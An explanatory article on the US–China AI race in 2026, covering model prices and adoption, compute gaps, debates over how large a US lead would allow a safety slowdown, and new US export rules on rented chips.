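Fable cost four times as much as K3, but K3 cost almost three times as much as OpenAI's budget model. The test, which covered only one task, is therefore better evidence that an expensive model is a poor choice for an easy job than that Chinese models are cheap.

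Some companies have saved money by switching to Chinese models. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that runs other companies' routine work with AI agents, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of that work to a model from MiniMax. It still uses Anthropic's models for work that customers are waiting for, and its founder said he would use only Anthropic's if cost weren't a problem. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models.

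On OpenRouter, where developers can choose among hundreds of models, Chinese models were used more than US ones for the first time in June 2026, and their share exceeded 60% in July. Chinese models also account for 41.4% of downloads of generative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, five percentage points more than US ones. Both measures favour Chinese developers, because companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in OpenRouter's data and the best US models can't be downloaded. Among consumer apps outside China, ChatGPT has more downloads than all its US competitors combined, and Chinese apps trail the US ones.

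The popularity of Chinese models has not brought in much revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence sees no clear route to profit for any of the Chinese labs.

Chinese companies may have other reasons to give models away. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, argues that open releases bring prestige, undercut US companies' revenue and could eventually lead customers to Chinese cloud services. If so, low revenue isn't a sign that the strategy is failing. Stanford HAI had already judged in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that Chinese models seemed to have caught up or pulled ahead in adoption.

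The strongest version of this view is that having the best model hardly matters commercially. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire argues that a model with 80% of the best model's capability at 20% of the cost will win far more customers than one that is slightly better and much more expensive. This is plausible for tasks like building the coffee website, which cheap models can already do.

Customers are probably less likely to settle for a cheaper model on work that no model yet does well, because none is good enough. On the tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts and the best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6%. Sonnet 5.5 also has the same list price as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the better model wouldn't necessarily cost more.

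By November, US companies had matched some Chinese prices. The figures below are from ITHome's report on Arena's front-end coding ranking for the week of 16 November. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Country | Rating | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | 1,824 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | US | 1,772 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | US | 1,754 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
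| Qwen4-Max | China | 1,751 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 1,683 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

K3.1 Pro was no longer cheaper than Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol, and voters preferred both to it. Qwen4-Max still offered good value, nearly tying with GPT-6.2 Sol at less than half the output price. List prices are only a rough guide, because a model with a lower price per token can cost more per job if it uses more tokens.

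Some customers won't use Chinese models, however cheap they are. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, said people vastly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because they come from China. A company can keep its data private by running a Chinese model on its own computers, but nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the training data contained, so the company can't rule out that the model would add hidden weaknesses to the code it writes.

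### Chips and the number of copies

Two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of work out of them. Each running copy of a model needs chips and memory, and faster chips let each copy do more in a day. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times China's computing power, which would let the US run about nine times as many copies of an equally demanding model. If China used half its computing power for research and the US used the same absolute amount, the US would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else.

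This matters most for work that needs many copies of a model running at once, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws or doing office work across an economy. It matters less for a single difficult result, such as a new exploit, which one copy might produce.

Releasing open weights partly gets around the chip shortage, because customers supply the chips. Polsia, for example, runs its MiniMax model on servers in the United States. A Chinese company can therefore gain users abroad without having the computing power to serve them, though it may earn nothing from them. But releasing weights can't give China's own researchers or military more chips.

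### How much room the US has to slow down

The choice of gap affects policy because some people want the US to slow AI development only as much as its lead allows. Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments also seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He writes that any slowdown within democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because a longer one, he argues, would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

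Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". His proposals include keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Qian replies that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Several people Qian met on a trip to Washington said the US needed to be further ahead before it could be comfortable slowing down, but when asked how far, none gave a clear answer. If the answer is always "further", people can use a lead of any size to argue against slowing down.

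Qian also argues that people confuse the frontier gap with other supposed Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity, data and the popularity of open models, most of which do little to advance the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but lacks the advanced chips to use more of it for AI. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

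Qian is right that popularity on OpenRouter is weak evidence of who will build the most capable model, but someone who cares mainly about economic influence could reasonably count it. Even among measures of ability, the US lead over Chinese models released in July and August 2026 varies a great deal.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end web pages | Kimi K3 | None |
| PostTrainBench | Kimi K3 | Under two months |
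| CAISI's cyber estimate | GLM-5.3 | About four months |
| Epoch's general index | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Kimi K3 | More than seven months |

Someone worried about AI that improves itself might focus on PostTrainBench, where the lag suggests that the US would have almost no time to slow down before China caught up. The lag on FrontierMath suggests it would have several times as long. Both lags measure how long ago US models reached China's current level, but the time available for a slowdown depends on how long China would need to reach the current US level. That could take longer, especially if US companies released fewer new models for Chinese developers to learn from.

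Amodei believes an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. None of these leads is long enough to provide that time, so his plan needs either a lead much longer than six months or an agreement with China.

Those aims may conflict. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips does not stop it. If the model's assumptions hold, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing could matter more than export controls.

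Parrack thinks the US can slow down even with a short lead, because its advantage in computing power is worth years. The US could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and running models. This works only if the US can protect its models from theft, and Parrack cites RAND's finding that the leading labs aren't on track to withstand an attack by a state.

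Chinese commentators also disagree about which capabilities matter. In a Huxiu essay, Wang Lingyi stressed reliability on long jobs more than cleverness, while Yu Xiaohui told China Daily that difficult reasoning and tool use were weak points. ITHome argued that the spread of first places across Artificial Analysis's nine tests deserved more attention than the overall ranking, since no model led on all nine. In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping committed China to open source, which fits a strategy based on wide use. ChinaTalk's staff questioned whether that commitment would last.

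### The November rule on rented chips

A new US rule could lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese companies to rent US chips abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and renting had become the main way Chinese companies got access to US chips. Most of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia, though ByteDance also uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

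The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Its effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and how well it can trace who uses a data centre.

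Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The estimate comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and a company facing new restrictions may have reason to exaggerate their effect.

A developer's lag grows between releases, so its average lag is its lag on release day plus half the time between releases. Releasing a model every 12 months instead of every six would add three months to the average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The national lag would grow by less if other Chinese developers released models in between.

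Chinese companies have been preparing for shortages. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based partly on observations at the July conference in Shanghai, describes an industry adapting to its lack of computing power. Beijing can also retaliate. NDTV reports that US officials have been wary of tougher measures because China could restrict exports of rare earths, which US manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

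The rule should affect Chinese research more than the use of Chinese models abroad. A lab that loses its rented chips can run fewer experiments and train fewer models, but foreign companies can keep running models they have already downloaded.
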